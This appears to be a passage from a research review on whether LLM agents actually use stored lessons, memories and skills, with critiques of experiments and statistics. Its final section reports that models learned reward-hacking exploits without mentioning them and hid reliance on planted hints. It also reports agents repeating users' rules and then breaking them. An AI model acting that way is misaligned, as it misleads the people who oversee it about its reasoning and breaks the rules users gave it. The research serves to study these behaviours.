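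Extra text doesn't always help. *VibeMemBench* (2026) replaced the past experience in a coding agent's prompt with four sentences about a woman who cooks dumplings, the weather and a cat. Three models' success rates were 0.7 to 3.4 points lower than with no memory, differences that chance could explain, whereas real experience did help. The irrelevant passage wasn't matched in length to the real experience, and coding agents may respond differently from web agents, so this result doesn't settle the question about ReasoningBank.

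Chance may also explain part of the puzzle. The four WebArena sites in the study had 106 to 187 tasks each. If the outcomes in two conditions are independent, the standard error of the difference between them on one site is about 5 to 7 points. Filler could therefore remove half of an 8-point benefit on one site, and the loss would be too small to detect. The similar results across three models make it less likely that chance explains the whole pattern, but small effects could still have gone unnoticed.

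### Lessons that made agents fail

Zhao and colleagues propose several reasons why lessons influence agents only weakly. The first is the content of the lessons. They examined WebArena tasks on which an agent succeeded without lessons but failed with them, and found that most of the failures fell into three types. In a distraction, the lesson draws the agent away from what the user wanted. In overreliance, the agent trusts advice about a page that doesn't match the page in front of it. In premature inference, the agent assumes from the lesson what it will find or what will work, and stops checking.

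| Model | Distraction | Overreliance | Premature inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19–45% | 27–33% | 23–50% |
| Qwen3-32B | 62–79% | 8–13% | 13–29% |
| Qwen3-14B | 61–87% | 0–11% | 7–39% |

The ranges cover the four websites. Distraction was the main problem for the Qwen models, while Gemini's failures were spread more evenly.

In one printed example, a user wants the names and prices of Anker chargers. The agent with lessons follows a lesson about using precise keywords and types "Anker chargers" into the search box, but the excerpt doesn't show it pressing Enter. It sees unrelated products, applies another lesson, about what to do when a search finds nothing, and tells the user that there are no Anker chargers. Without lessons, the agent presses Enter and finds several.

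The scoring of another example seems wrong. A user asks how much refund to expect for an order cancelled in 2022. The lessons lead the agent to an order from the right year, dated October 2022, but it decides not to open the order's details because a lesson advises against it. It reports $2,126.32, which counts as a failure. Without lessons, the agent opens a different order and reports $365.42, which counts as a success. But a third example in the paper dates this order to 17 May 2023, so the user can't have cancelled it in 2022.

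The verdicts include written reasons, which suggests a language model produced them. When Ouyang and colleagues checked their own judge model on WebArena's shopping tasks, it was right 72.7% of the time. If the judge here was no better, some of the supposed failures may have been successes.

Even so, the examples suggest that agents don't always disregard lessons. In the charger and refund cases, the agent cites a numbered lesson as it decides what to do. If the lesson did cause the mistake, the agent was faithfully following bad advice.

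### Gains and losses can cancel out

The percentages for each site also indicate how many failures there were. On the shopping site, Gemini's shares were 45.2%, 32.3% and 22.6%, which match 14, 10 and 7 of 31 failures. The smallest totals that match the percentages for each of the four sites add up to 84 failures among 584 tasks. So Gemini succeeded without lessons and failed with them on at least 14% of the tasks.

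If g is the number of tasks an agent gains because of its lessons, l is the number it loses, and n is the total, then

change in success rate = (g − l) / n

share of outcomes that change = (g + l) / n

Lessons can have a large influence even when the average success rate stays the same. Suppose the agent solved 84 of the 584 tasks only with lessons and another 84 only without them. Its success rate would be the same in both conditions, although 29% of the outcomes would differ.

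Some of the 84 failures may also have had nothing to do with lessons. The paper gives a temperature of 0.7 for the ReasoningBank agent, which would make its actions partly random, so some outcomes would change if the researchers ran the same prompt twice. But the paper also describes the agent's decoding as greedy, which means always choosing the most likely token, and the two settings are incompatible.

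*Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of memory in robot-control models, shows how large this background variation can be. When researchers swapped in a memory containing a different fact, 14.2% of outcomes changed. When the new memory contained the same fact, 13.1% changed. In a control that altered the stored numbers by the smallest amount the computer could represent, 11.9% changed. The control also used the routine that installs a memory, so that routine may have contributed to the changes. Without the control, someone could easily have mistaken the 14.2% for evidence that the robot used the fact. A test of lessons needs a similar baseline, such as repeated runs with the original lesson in place.

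### What the gradients can show

Zhao and colleagues also suggest that models give lessons little weight internally. They used a version of Integrated Gradients, a method that estimates how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output.

A gradient measures how much the output would change if an input changed by a tiny amount. It can be misleading when an effect has already reached its maximum. Take a model whose output rises with its input until the input reaches 1, and then stays flat: F(x) = min(x, 1). At x = 2 the gradient is zero, as if the input didn't matter, even though the output would be 0 without it. Integrated Gradients avoids this by moving the input in small steps from a neutral baseline x′ to its real value and adding up the gradients along the way:

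IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i] dα

With a baseline of 0, the gradient in this example is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half. The result is 2 × ½ = 1, so the input gets credit for the whole output.

The researchers divided ExpeL prompts for ALFWorld into the system instruction, the lessons, the stored trajectories and the current trajectory, then scored each part at every layer (stage of computation) of the model. In Qwen3-32B, the lessons scored low throughout, whether they were intact, corrupted or irrelevant. Stored trajectories had moderate, steady scores, and the current trajectory scored highest in the later layers. Smaller Qwen3 models showed similar patterns. When the researchers left the lesson slot empty, its score rose in the early layers and then fell, which suggests that a high score doesn't always indicate useful content.

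Their calculation was simpler than the formula above. To save computing resources, they used an approximation that averages ordinary gradients over the tokens in a prompt segment:

score = (1/k) × Σ ‖∂L / ∂e_i‖

k is the number of tokens, e_i is the list of numbers that represents token i, and L is the loss, which measures how poorly the model predicts the output. The vertical bars denote the size of the gradient. This approximation uses no baseline or path, so it can miss effects that have reached their maximum, as in the example. Averaging can also hide a lesson's influence if only one of its 31 words matters. Zhao and colleagues justify the approximation with earlier work that found a strong correlation between such gradients and a score based on the model's attention.

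A more serious problem is that the scores come from the prompt just before the agent's final action. Suppose the booking agent reads "Collect the details before opening the form" and does so. Its final action is to click the submit button. By then, the completed form is enough to explain the click, and the lesson adds little. The lesson's effect is already part of the current trajectory, where the method found the highest scores.

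Low scores at the last step therefore don't distinguish an agent that ignored its lessons from one that followed them early on. The same objection applies to stored trajectories, which nevertheless scored higher, perhaps because they show the command format that the agent needs for every action, including the last. Measuring scores at the first step as well would test lessons more fairly.

The attribution results also raise the possibility that the agent sees its lessons at the wrong time. The same group's follow-up, *Rethinking Experience Utilization in Self-Evolving Language Model Agents* (2026), let agents consult experience only when they needed it.

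### Tasks where experience may not help

Agents may not need experience for some of the tasks. Zhao and colleagues found that agents were least sensitive to changes on benchmarks such as HotpotQA, GPQA, MMLU and FEVER, where models already know many of the relevant facts. They tested this explanation with ExpeL on two more sets of questions, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, which require combining facts from several documents. Each test used 100 questions, and the scores are the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference.

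| Experience in the prompt | 2Wiki, Qwen3-32B | MuSiQue, Qwen3-32B | 2Wiki, Qwen3-14B | MuSiQue, Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 62 | 48 | 60 | 37 |
| Trajectories: empty | 65 | 43 | 58 | 42 |
| Trajectories: shuffled | 63 | 46 | 55 | 42 |
| Trajectories: irrelevant | 63 | 47 | 60 | 41 |
| Lessons: empty | 63 | 47 | 60 | 34 |
| Lessons: corrupt | 64 | 44 | 58 | 44 |
| Lessons: irrelevant | 65 | 45 | 59 | 40 |
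| Lessons: filler | 64 | 45 | 56 | 44 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that neither trajectories nor lessons had much influence on these questions. The samples are too small to support this. For a score of 62 out of 100, the standard error is

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 100) ≈ 0.049

or about 5 points. The difference between 62 and 65 would have a standard error of nearly 7 points if the two scores came from separate samples. A true gain of 10 points or a true loss of 5 could easily produce such a result, so 62 against 65 shows nothing either way. Detecting a real 5-point difference four times out of five would take about 1,500 questions in each condition.

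Using the same questions in every condition makes the comparison more precise, by an amount that depends on how many individual answers changed. The three extra correct answers could come from three changed answers, or from 23 of which 13 became correct and 10 became incorrect. Even three changes in the same direction would be weak evidence, because if each change were equally likely to help or hurt, all three would go the same way a quarter of the time.

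The scores on MuSiQue also cast doubt on the explanation that the models already knew enough. With unchanged experience, Qwen3-32B answered 48% of the questions correctly and Qwen3-14B answered 37%, so both had plenty of room to improve. Perhaps the stored experience did not help with the questions they got wrong.

Generic lessons may also recommend what a capable model would do anyway, such as looking up an exact name when results conflict. Removing such a lesson changes nothing, even if the model reads it and agrees with it every time. To test whether a lesson can influence an agent, researchers need one that recommends something the agent wouldn't otherwise do.

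### Advice that contradicts the model

For *The Compliance Trap*, Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026) wrote short passages of advice for WebArena tasks and added them to the agent's prompt. Some passages were helpful, some were plausible but wrong, and some were good advice for a different task on the same website. For a task that involved reviewing a product, the helpful passage directed the agent to the product's page. The wrong one directed it to the account dashboard and warned that the form on the product page often failed to load.

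Chen and colleagues measured actions as well as success. They used a judge model to compare the agent's first action with and without the wrong advice and determine whether the agent had followed it. The last two columns below cover only the tasks where the agent followed the advice.

| Model | Followed the wrong advice | Success without advice | Success with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 63% | 23.4% | 21.3% |
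| Gemma 4 26B | 63% | 38.1% | 30.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69% | 26.4% | 17.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72% | 46.3% | 27.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 66% | 49.0% | 23.5% |

Gemma 4 E4B followed the wrong advice on 47 tasks, but its success rate on them fell by only 2.1 points, or one task, because it had already been failing most of them. A researcher who looked only at success would have concluded that the advice barely influenced this model, although it changed the first action in most cases.

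Irrelevant advice changed success by only −2.6 to +4.5 points in the three models with published results. Two of these models, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B, had followed wrong advice on about two thirds of tasks. So an agent whose success barely changes when irrelevant text is added to the prompt may still be reading its memory and correctly deciding that the text doesn't apply. The same explanation could apply to the results for irrelevant and filler lessons in Zhao and colleagues' study.

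Chen and colleagues also found some evidence that good advice is often redundant. On tasks where the agent had no firm strategy of its own, it adopted wrong advice 25 to 41 percentage points more often than helpful advice. They attribute this gap to helpful advice often matching what the agent would have done anyway, so following it produces no observable change.

This experiment probably exaggerates the effects, because Chen and colleagues selected its 77 tasks for being sensitive to memory. They therefore built a second benchmark, MemTrapBench, with 231 browser tasks that were not selected for this. Wrong advice lowered success there by 9.5 to 26.0 points across four models, while irrelevant advice changed it by less than 3 points. The advice on both benchmarks was specific and mentioned real buttons and pages, and agents saw it at every step. Many lessons that agents write themselves are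 vaguer, so these results show that a lesson can steer an agent, but not how often ordinary lessons do.

### Removing one piece of knowledge

Memories that contain facts about the current task clearly affect agents' performance. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) describes agents that learned, through training, to save notes in files before the software cleared their prompts. Blanking the notes lowered average success by 14.1 points, and replacing them with notes from another task in the same environment lowered it by 11.5. Unlike in the filler experiment, other text did not make up for the loss of the original notes.

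*StateWise* (2026) compared correct, corrupted and missing records in 150 cases, changing only one record in each. A single wrong record reduced task completion and led to unsafe actions. Deleting it reduced the harm but left the agent without information it needed. A test that only deletes a memory can therefore underestimate the damage its content could do.

These memories record the state of an unfinished job, so the agent may have no other way to get the information. An agent can more easily do without a general lesson such as "refine the search". *Is this machine playing?* (2026) tests more directly what an agent has learned from experience. Agents spent 30 hours exploring a simulated world and wrote what they learned in memory files. The world started with 12 blocks, enough for two towers, and almost all of the agents discovered that they could make more blocks by throwing a rock hard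 enough.

The researchers erased every mention of this technique from one agent's files and compared the edited agent with the original over five one-hour runs for each of four goals. When the goal was to build as many towers as possible, the average fell from six towers to two, the number the original blocks allowed. Scores on the other three goals didn't change.

This result is more informative than a general fall in success, because the agent lost only the ability that depended on the knowledge the researchers removed. If the edit had merely disrupted the prompt, the other scores would probably have fallen too. The experiment covered only one agent and one trick, which a model would be unlikely to guess.

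## When lessons do change what agents do

The tower-building agent lost an ability when researchers deleted one technique from its notes. Most of the text that memory systems give an agent has far less effect, partly because it is irrelevant to the task and partly because the agent doesn't act on it. Xu, Li and Xu (2026) measured both in *Delivered, Not Used* with a method called MemUse, which traces individual memory entries through the records of finished episodes.

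The episodes come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems from 12 Python projects. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna worked through all 500 in order, four times with each of four memory set-ups (8,000 episodes) and four times without memory. Only some of the memories held lessons from the agent's own work.

| Memory system | Where the entries come from | How the agent gets them |
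|---|---|---|
| MemGovern | A fixed set of cards about bugs that other people discussed and fixed on GitHub | The agent searches for cards and opens them |
| Mem0 (two versions) | The agent's earlier episodes | The software adds some at the start, and the agent can search for more |
| TencentDB Agent Memory | The agent's earlier episodes | Every prompt includes general working principles and an index, and the agent can open full entries |

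Mem0 and TencentDB started each run empty and filled up as the agent worked. Separate calls to the same model wrote most of the entries, much as in Reflexion. For Mem0, those calls included what the agent had said but not its tool calls or their results, so the entries relied on the agent's account of each episode, with no way to check it.

### How MemUse decides that an agent used an entry

A judge model reads the record of an episode and rates each entry on five points: whether it applies to the task, whether the evidence supports it, whether it gave the agent new information, whether it influenced an action, and whether that action helped or did harm.

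The fourth rating is the hardest, and the judge's instructions give an example. An entry states that a function needs a delay between retries. The agent first sees the entry at step 6 and adds the delay at step 7 without mentioning the entry. The judge's verdict depends on what the agent did at step 4.

| What the agent did at step 4 | Verdict on the entry |
|---|---|
| Planned to add a delay | No established influence |
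| Asked whether the retries needed a delay | Undetermined |
| Printed the function's code, which had no delay | The agent acted on the entry |

This rules out some false credit, but it doesn't test whether the agent would have acted differently without the entry. In the last case, a capable agent might have added the delay anyway. The method can also miss real influence. An action that follows general advice, such as running the tests, counts only if some detail of it comes from the entry, and many of the lessons agents write are this general. The judge also saw the correct fix for each problem, and Xu and colleagues did not measure how often people would agree with its ratings.

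| | MemGovern | Mem0 (both versions) | TencentDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of delivered entries that were relevant | 15% | 1.4% | 28% |
| Relevant entries that the agent did not use | 51% | 77–80% | 75% |
| Entries the agent acted on | 112 | 281 | 321 |
| Of these, entries that helped | 84 | 194 | 143 |
| Of these, entries that did harm | 10 | 4 | 2 |

An entry counts as unused if the agent didn't act on it, mention it, or use it to find a fuller version. Redundancy only partly explains why entries went unused, since about half of the unused relevant entries in MemGovern and Mem0, and 90% in TencentDB, contained something new to the agent. TencentDB's 28% also makes it look better than it is, because most of that figure comes from the block of general principles, which the judge always rated relevant.

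When the agent did act on an entry, doing so usually helped, though for 30% of these entries the judge couldn't tell what effect the action had. About half of the uses began after the step at which the agent first saw the entry, and one in nine began at least five steps later. A test of only the agent's next action would have missed these later uses.

Most of the help came from complete texts. TencentDB's full skills made up 2% of the text it delivered but 86% of the entries that helped. Its indexes and previews mainly led the agent to open longer texts.

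### Useful lessons in failed episodes

The agent solved between 72.7% and 73.4% of the problems with memory and 73.0% without it. The largest difference, 0.4 points, was smaller than the variation across the four runs without memory, which ranged from 71.8% to 75.0%. Memory therefore had no clear effect on the success rate.

This is because the agent made beneficial use of an entry in only 383 episodes, about 5% of the total, and most of those left little to gain. In 260 of them, the agent without memory had solved the problem all four times. Another 79 involved problems it had never solved, and 73 of those still failed. That leaves six successes on problems it had never solved and 44 episodes on problems it had sometimes solved. Even if a memory entry had turned all 50 from failure into success, the overall rate would have risen by only about 0.6 points.

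Of the episodes with beneficial use, 23.2% failed, which is close to the failure rate without memory. Five of the 16 episodes with harmful use succeeded. In one of those five, the agent had to fix a bug in Sphinx, a program that generates documentation. It opened a skill about a different bug and spent several steps in the wrong component. A test at step 7 ruled that component out, and the agent fixed the right file two steps later.

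Deleting every false entry would have removed some helpful ones and left most of the harmful ones in place. The evidence contradicted only three of the 16 harmful entries, and five others gave advice that was irrelevant to the task. Ten entries helped even though the evidence contradicted them, for instance because the agent tested a suggested fix, saw it fail, and found the actual cause.

### Skills written before a task

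Helpful entries in MemUse reached too few episodes to change the success rate much, but better guidance can change it a great deal. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied skills, which are folders of written instructions that may also include scripts, templates and reference files. Its 87 tasks call for specialist knowledge, and each comes with skills chosen by its contributors. The skills must cover a class of problems and can't contain the answer to a particular task.

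With these curated skills, the average success rate across 18 combinations of model and agent software rose from 33.9% to 50.5%. For three of these combinations, Li and colleagues also had the agent write its own skills and then solve the task using only those skills. The self-written skills column below is calculated from the reported differences.

| Agent | No skills | Self-written skills | Curated skills |
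|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Self-written skills lowered success by 8.1 to 11.5 points, while curated skills raised it by 18.2 to 24.8 points. The model, software and tasks are the same within each row, so these agents clearly respond to the guidance they get. If they had ignored written skills, they would have scored about the same with curated skills as with none.

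The losses from self-written skills are weaker evidence of influence, because only some of them came from agents following bad advice. Li and colleagues examined the trajectories and found three causes: the agent never discovered the skills it had written, it wrote skills instead of working on the task, or it used a skill that was wrong but confidently worded.

The size of the gains also needs some caution, because Li and colleagues rejected candidate tasks for the benchmark if skills made no measurable difference on them. Curated skills can also include working scripts, which save effort that a sentence of advice does not. The gains were largest in natural science (28.8 points) and much smaller in software engineering (11.6) and mathematics (9.7), probably because models already know more about the last two.

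An agent that writes a skill before it attempts a task can draw only on the task description and its weights, so it may write down its own misconceptions and then read them back as instructions. A lesson drawn from experience can contain information found in neither, such as the ten-minute limit on the booking site. The poor results in SkillsBench show that a model's confidence in its own written advice is a poor guide to the advice's quality, but they don't show that lessons from experience are harmful.

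### Skills from runs that passed a check

In *Learning by Doing*, Chalef, Evans and colleagues (2026) started from completed attempts at tasks instead. They work for Zep AI, which sells the system they tested. A strong model, Claude Opus 5.5, attempted each task, and the benchmark's own checker decided whether it had succeeded. Other models then turned records of these attempts into skills. Every claim in a skill had to cite events in the record, and software checked that those events existed. Only successful attempts could support a step in a procedure. Three weaker models then attempted the same tasks with and without the skills.

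| Benchmark | Tasks | Gain in success, in points |
|---|---|---|
| τ³-bench (customer service for a bank) | 97 | 5.2 to 15.5 |
| AppWorld (everyday apps) | 147 | 4.5 to 18.8 |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym (office work under written policies) | 625 | 8.4 to 11.4 |

The ranges cover three models at different levels of reasoning effort, 26 combinations in all, and success rose in every one.

Agents with skills also had a longer prompt and an extra tool for opening skills. Either could have affected the results, but they are unlikely to be the main explanation. The weaker models gained 17.0 points on the bank tasks that the strong model had passed in all four attempts, and 0.6 points on those it had never passed. The prompt and the tool were the same for both groups of tasks, but only the first group had skills drawn from successful runs on its own tasks.

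The results differ from those in SkillsBench for more than one reason. These writers had a record of the work and an outside check on the outcome, but the weaker models also used a stronger model's experience and repeated the same tasks it had done. Some of the bank skills included the names of hidden tools, which end in a number that nobody could guess. Looking up such a name does use memory, but it is more like copying a password than learning a strategy.

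Another test comes closer to an agent learning from itself. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, played 204 training games in ALFWorld, and Chalef and colleagues compiled 22 skills from the records. With these skills, the same model's success rate on games in new rooms rose from 42.8% to 75.4%. The prompt in that test always included the same worked example, about putting an object in a place. On tasks that involved heating an object, which the example didn't cover, success rose from 4% to 65%. When the example matched the type of task, the skills raised overall success only from 74.6% to 82.8%. Much of the larger gain therefore came from knowledge that one good example could also supply.

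A model can write a wrong rule even when it merges checked runs, as happened with the grid puzzles. In one AppWorld scenario, one version of the task was about songs the user had "liked and downloaded," and another was about songs "liked or downloaded." The compiler merged the two procedures and kept only one rule. Two of the tested combinations did worse on this scenario with skills than without them.

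### Rules that agents read but don't follow

In the studies so far, an agent could fail because a lesson was bad or because the agent didn't follow it. To separate these causes, *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used rules from a user's corrections, such as "clean temporary files before finishing." Users are seldom wrong about their own preferences, so when an agent breaks one of these rules, the fault is probably in the agent's behaviour rather than in the rule.

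One study built 19 new tasks from 142 cases in which one person had corrected a coding agent. The tasks included 29 checks on whether an agent followed that person's preferences, which the task descriptions left out. Six models attempted the tasks under five conditions.

| What the agent had | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
| No rules | 31.6% |
| Memories of past corrections that Mem0 retrieved | 42.5% |
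| The full list of 29 rules | 55.0% |
| Only the rules relevant to the task | 54.0% |
| The relevant rules, with conditions for when they apply and checks on the result | 70.1% |

Even with the right rules in the prompt, agents broke nearly half of them, which Zhou and colleagues call the access–compliance gap. Including only the relevant rules changed the result by just one percentage point, or about two of the 174 judgements, so poor retrieval can't be the main reason for the violations.

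Sometimes an agent acknowledged the correction or repeated the rule in its plan, then delivered work that went against it. At other times it recognized the preference but put finishing the task first. A reader therefore can't conclude that an agent followed a lesson just because it quoted the lesson.

The last row of the table should be read differently from the others, because in that condition software evaluated the agent's behaviour against explicit criteria. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the software enforcing the lesson, and a lesson that works only because something else enforces it doesn't explain much about the agent.

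A larger experiment shows the effect rules can have as text alone. Simulated users corrected the agents during a learning phase. Zhou and colleagues then froze the rules and gave the agents new tasks. The table shows how often a response broke at least one preference.

| Benchmark and model | No memory | Relevant rules as text | Rules with checks and revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8% | 49.8% | 34.7% |
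| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 55.5% | 39.2% |
| ClawArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8% | 84.7% | 68.8% |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5% | 14.3% | 13.6% |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2% | 14.1% | 12.6% |
| MemoryArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8% | 17.2% | 14.5% |

On MemoryArena, a set of travel-planning tasks, the text accounted for nearly all of the effect. On ClawArena, the same kind of text removed about half of the violations for the two GPT models but only a seventh for Haiku. The influence of a written rule therefore depends heavily on the model and the task, and a result from one agent is weak evidence about another.

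Task scores differed by at most 1.6 points between the first and last columns, even though violations fell by as much as 65 points. As with the wrong advice in WebArena, success rates alone would not have shown the influence of these rules.

### Directives and descriptions

The wording of a lesson may explain some of the gap. The booking agent could store a description, "The session expired while I was looking for the cost code," or a directive, "Find the cost code before opening the form." With the description, the agent still has to work out what to do.

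In *Decision Context*, Vahdat and Vaezipoor (2026) built five memory systems, one after another, and tested them on 71 scenarios. In a typical scenario, the memory holds corrections from work on one company, and the agent has to apply them to work on another.

| What the memory provides | Average compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% |
| Raw excerpts from past sessions | 55% |
| Excerpts with labels that show which actions users corrected | 63% |
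| Past decisions, linked to the corrections that followed them | 70% |
| The same, plus rules that a model writes from the agent's own tool failures | 82% |
| Corrections and failures rewritten as directives, which appear when they apply | 95% |

The last system was also the most concise, adding an average of 159 tokens to each prompt, compared with 1,705 for the raw excerpts.

The 82% system is the most directly relevant to lessons from experience. A model read only the agent's tool calls and their results, looked for recurring failures and retries that worked, and wrote rules about them. In scenarios where nobody had corrected the agent, so that the rules came entirely from the record of what it had done, compliance rose from 0% to 78%.

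Vahdat and Vaezipoor noticed that agents using this system reliably followed the new rules but often ignored the users' corrections, which were still written as descriptions, so they rewrote everything as directives. But the rules and corrections differed in more than wording. Agents always saw the rules, under a heading that labeled them mandatory, but saw the corrections only when the software retrieved them.

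The rise from 55% to 95% has the same problem, because each system changed several things at once. Vahdat and Vaezipoor acknowledge that they can't separate the effects. They also built the benchmark and scoring rules themselves. A direct test would present the same lesson once as a description and once as a directive, in the same place and at the same moment.

They did test one wording change separately. Adding a one-sentence reason to each directive left compliance the same or slightly lower on every model they tried. They suggest that a model given a reason evaluates the rule and sometimes overrides it.

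If this holds for lessons in general, which typically contain a diagnosis and an instruction, the instruction may account for most of their effect. An agent could then change its behaviour as the lesson recommends even if the diagnosis is false, so the change would not be evidence for the diagnosis. Reasons may still be worth keeping because they can show when a rule no longer applies, as in the mobile site example.

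### Lessons at the moment of need

In those systems, the timing of the rules varied along with their wording. For each rule, the final version identifies the point in the original episode when the agent needed to know it to avoid the mistake, then delivers the rule when a later episode reaches a similar point. The booking agent, for instance, needs the advice about cost codes before it opens the form.

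ExpWeaver, a system from *Rethinking Experience Utilization in Self-Evolving Language Model Agents*, lets the agent choose when to retrieve past experience. The prompt includes a note that this experience is available. The agent can request it by writing a marker in its reasoning, and the software then retrieves entries that fit the current situation. The experiments kept the stored experience from four existing memory systems unchanged and varied only how it reached the agent. In nearly all comparisons, retrieval on demand did better than adding experience once at the start or at every step.

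Two control experiments tested why, using the models that requested experience most often. In one, the agent requested experience and got nothing. In the other, the software supplied experience at random moments, about as often as the agent would have requested it. The table shows scores for three of the 12 comparisons.

| Model, memory system and benchmark | Experience when requested | Nothing when requested | Experience at random moments |
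|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, ReasoningBank, ALFWorld | 73.4 | 71.6 | 68.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, G-Memory, ALFWorld | 83.3 | 75.4 | 71.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, ReasoningBank, ALFWorld | 91.8 | 86.6 | 84.3 |

The first two columns differ only in whether the agent received any content, so the gap between them estimates the content's effect. The gap ranged from 1.3 to 8.0 points across the 12 comparisons and averaged 3.4. Many of these gaps are small enough that each alone could be due to chance, but all 12 are in the same direction.

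More surprisingly, the last column shows that in ten of the 12 comparisons, agents given experience at random moments did worse than agents that chose the moments but received no experience. The interruptions may have distracted the agents, or the retrieved entries may have fitted those moments badly. Either way, experience from a useful store can lower success when it arrives at the wrong time.

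Agents requested experience mainly at the first step, and again after several failed searches for an object. They tended to do so when the model's probabilities were spread more widely over possible next words, a measure of its uncertainty. This fits the idea that agents turn to experience when they need it.

Some strong models rarely requested lessons when retrieval was on demand. With ReasoningBank, GPT-5.2 averaged 0.00 requests per task on all three benchmarks in the analysis, while Qwen3-32B averaged 2.17 on ALFWorld. For a model that makes no requests, retrieval on demand is almost the same as having no memory. If such a model does better than it would with lessons at every step, the improvement comes from leaving the lessons out. An agent with a full store of lessons may therefore appear to have learned from experience even though it has read none of them.

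The researchers also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with reinforcement learning under each arrangement. On ALFWorld, the version that retrieved experience on demand scored 5.3 points higher than the version given experience at the start and 8.0 points higher than the version given it at every step.

### What a second try does on its own

Tests of retrieval on demand needed a control with empty content because asking for help might itself improve the agent's work. Tests of reflection need a similar control because repeated attempts can succeed without any lessons, as they did in the Hippo tests.

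Renze and Guven (2024) measured this directly in *Self-Reflection in LLM Agents*. They gave nine models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then had each model retry the ones it got wrong. In the retry condition, the prompt revealed only that the first answer was wrong. In other conditions, it also included a reflection, such as an explanation of the error. The models are long out of date, but the design is still useful.

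| Model | First try | Retry only | Retry with an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 78.6% | 82.7% | 87.6% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 79.2% | 84.9% | 90.8% |
| Command R+ | 64.1% | 74.5% | 77.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 75.1% | 81.3% | 81.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 37.6% | 48.1% | 65.5% |

Like the benefit of memory in the filler experiment, the gain after reflection can be divided into the part from the retry and the part the explanation adds. GPT-4 gained 9.0 points, 4.1 from the retry and another 4.9 from the explanation. Gemini 1.5 Pro's entire gain came from the retry. Someone who compared only first attempts with attempts after reflection would have credited the explanation with the whole gain for both models.

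The first part can't be negative here, because the models retried only the questions they had missed and kept credit for the rest. It also takes little skill to produce. GPT-4 missed 214 questions and corrected 41 of them (19%) on the retry. On a question with four options, an agent that ruled out its wrong first answer and guessed at random among the other three would be right a third of the time.

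Even the second part doesn't show that a model can diagnose its own errors, because the models saw the correct answer when they wrote their explanations. Renze and Guven removed the answer from the text before the retry, but they note that the explanations still pointed towards it indirectly. An agent in ordinary use has no answer key, so its reflections could easily add less.

A retry control shows whether a reflection improves a second attempt, but not whether the diagnosis in it caused the improvement. Any fluent text about being careful and avoiding common errors might help as much. Researchers could test this by giving the agent a reflection written about a different task and comparing the result with the one it gets using its own reflection. If both helped equally, the details of the diagnosis would have made no difference.

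## How far the comparison with chain of thought holds

The experiments that altered lessons resemble older ones on chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts. Like lessons, this text is in ordinary language, and people often take it as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought also treated it as a way to interpret the model. The share was higher in some fields where mistakes can be dangerous, such as autonomous systems (17 of 27 papers).

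Researchers mostly check a chain of thought in one of two ways. They plant a hint in the question and see whether the model mentions it, or they edit the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Both tests can be adapted to lessons, but the link between a lesson and later behaviour differs from the link between reasoning and an answer.

### Planting a hint

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues introduced the hint test, in which they added a hint towards a particular answer to the prompt, such as an expert's supposed opinion. The models often gave that answer without mentioning the hint. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that this rules out the simplest picture, in which the question shapes the reasoning and the reasoning alone determines the answer.

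The usual score is

acknowledgement rate = (switches to the hinted answer where the reasoning acknowledges the hint) / (all switches to the hinted answer)

In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues gave models hints about the answers to questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its chain of thought 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The researchers also trained models on tasks where an exploit earned a high score. The models learned to use the exploits, but on most of the tasks they almost never mentioned doing so.

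*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran the hint test 41,832 times on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 multiple-choice questions. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. Hints given in words made the models switch answers 10,276 times, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had almost no relation to model size.

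Young scored the reasoning in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. In the other, a program searched for telltale phrases, and three other models judged the cases where it found none.

| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged, by Sonnet's judgement | Acknowledged, by phrases and three judges |
|---|---|---|
| It chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
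| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All hints | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The hint about an earlier conversation most resembles a stored memory, and it had the lowest acknowledgement rate by Sonnet's judgement. But the scores depend heavily on the method. The two figures for the professor hint suggest that models nearly always mentioned the professor but often didn't present the opinion as a reason for their answer. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here against 39% in the earlier study. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model.

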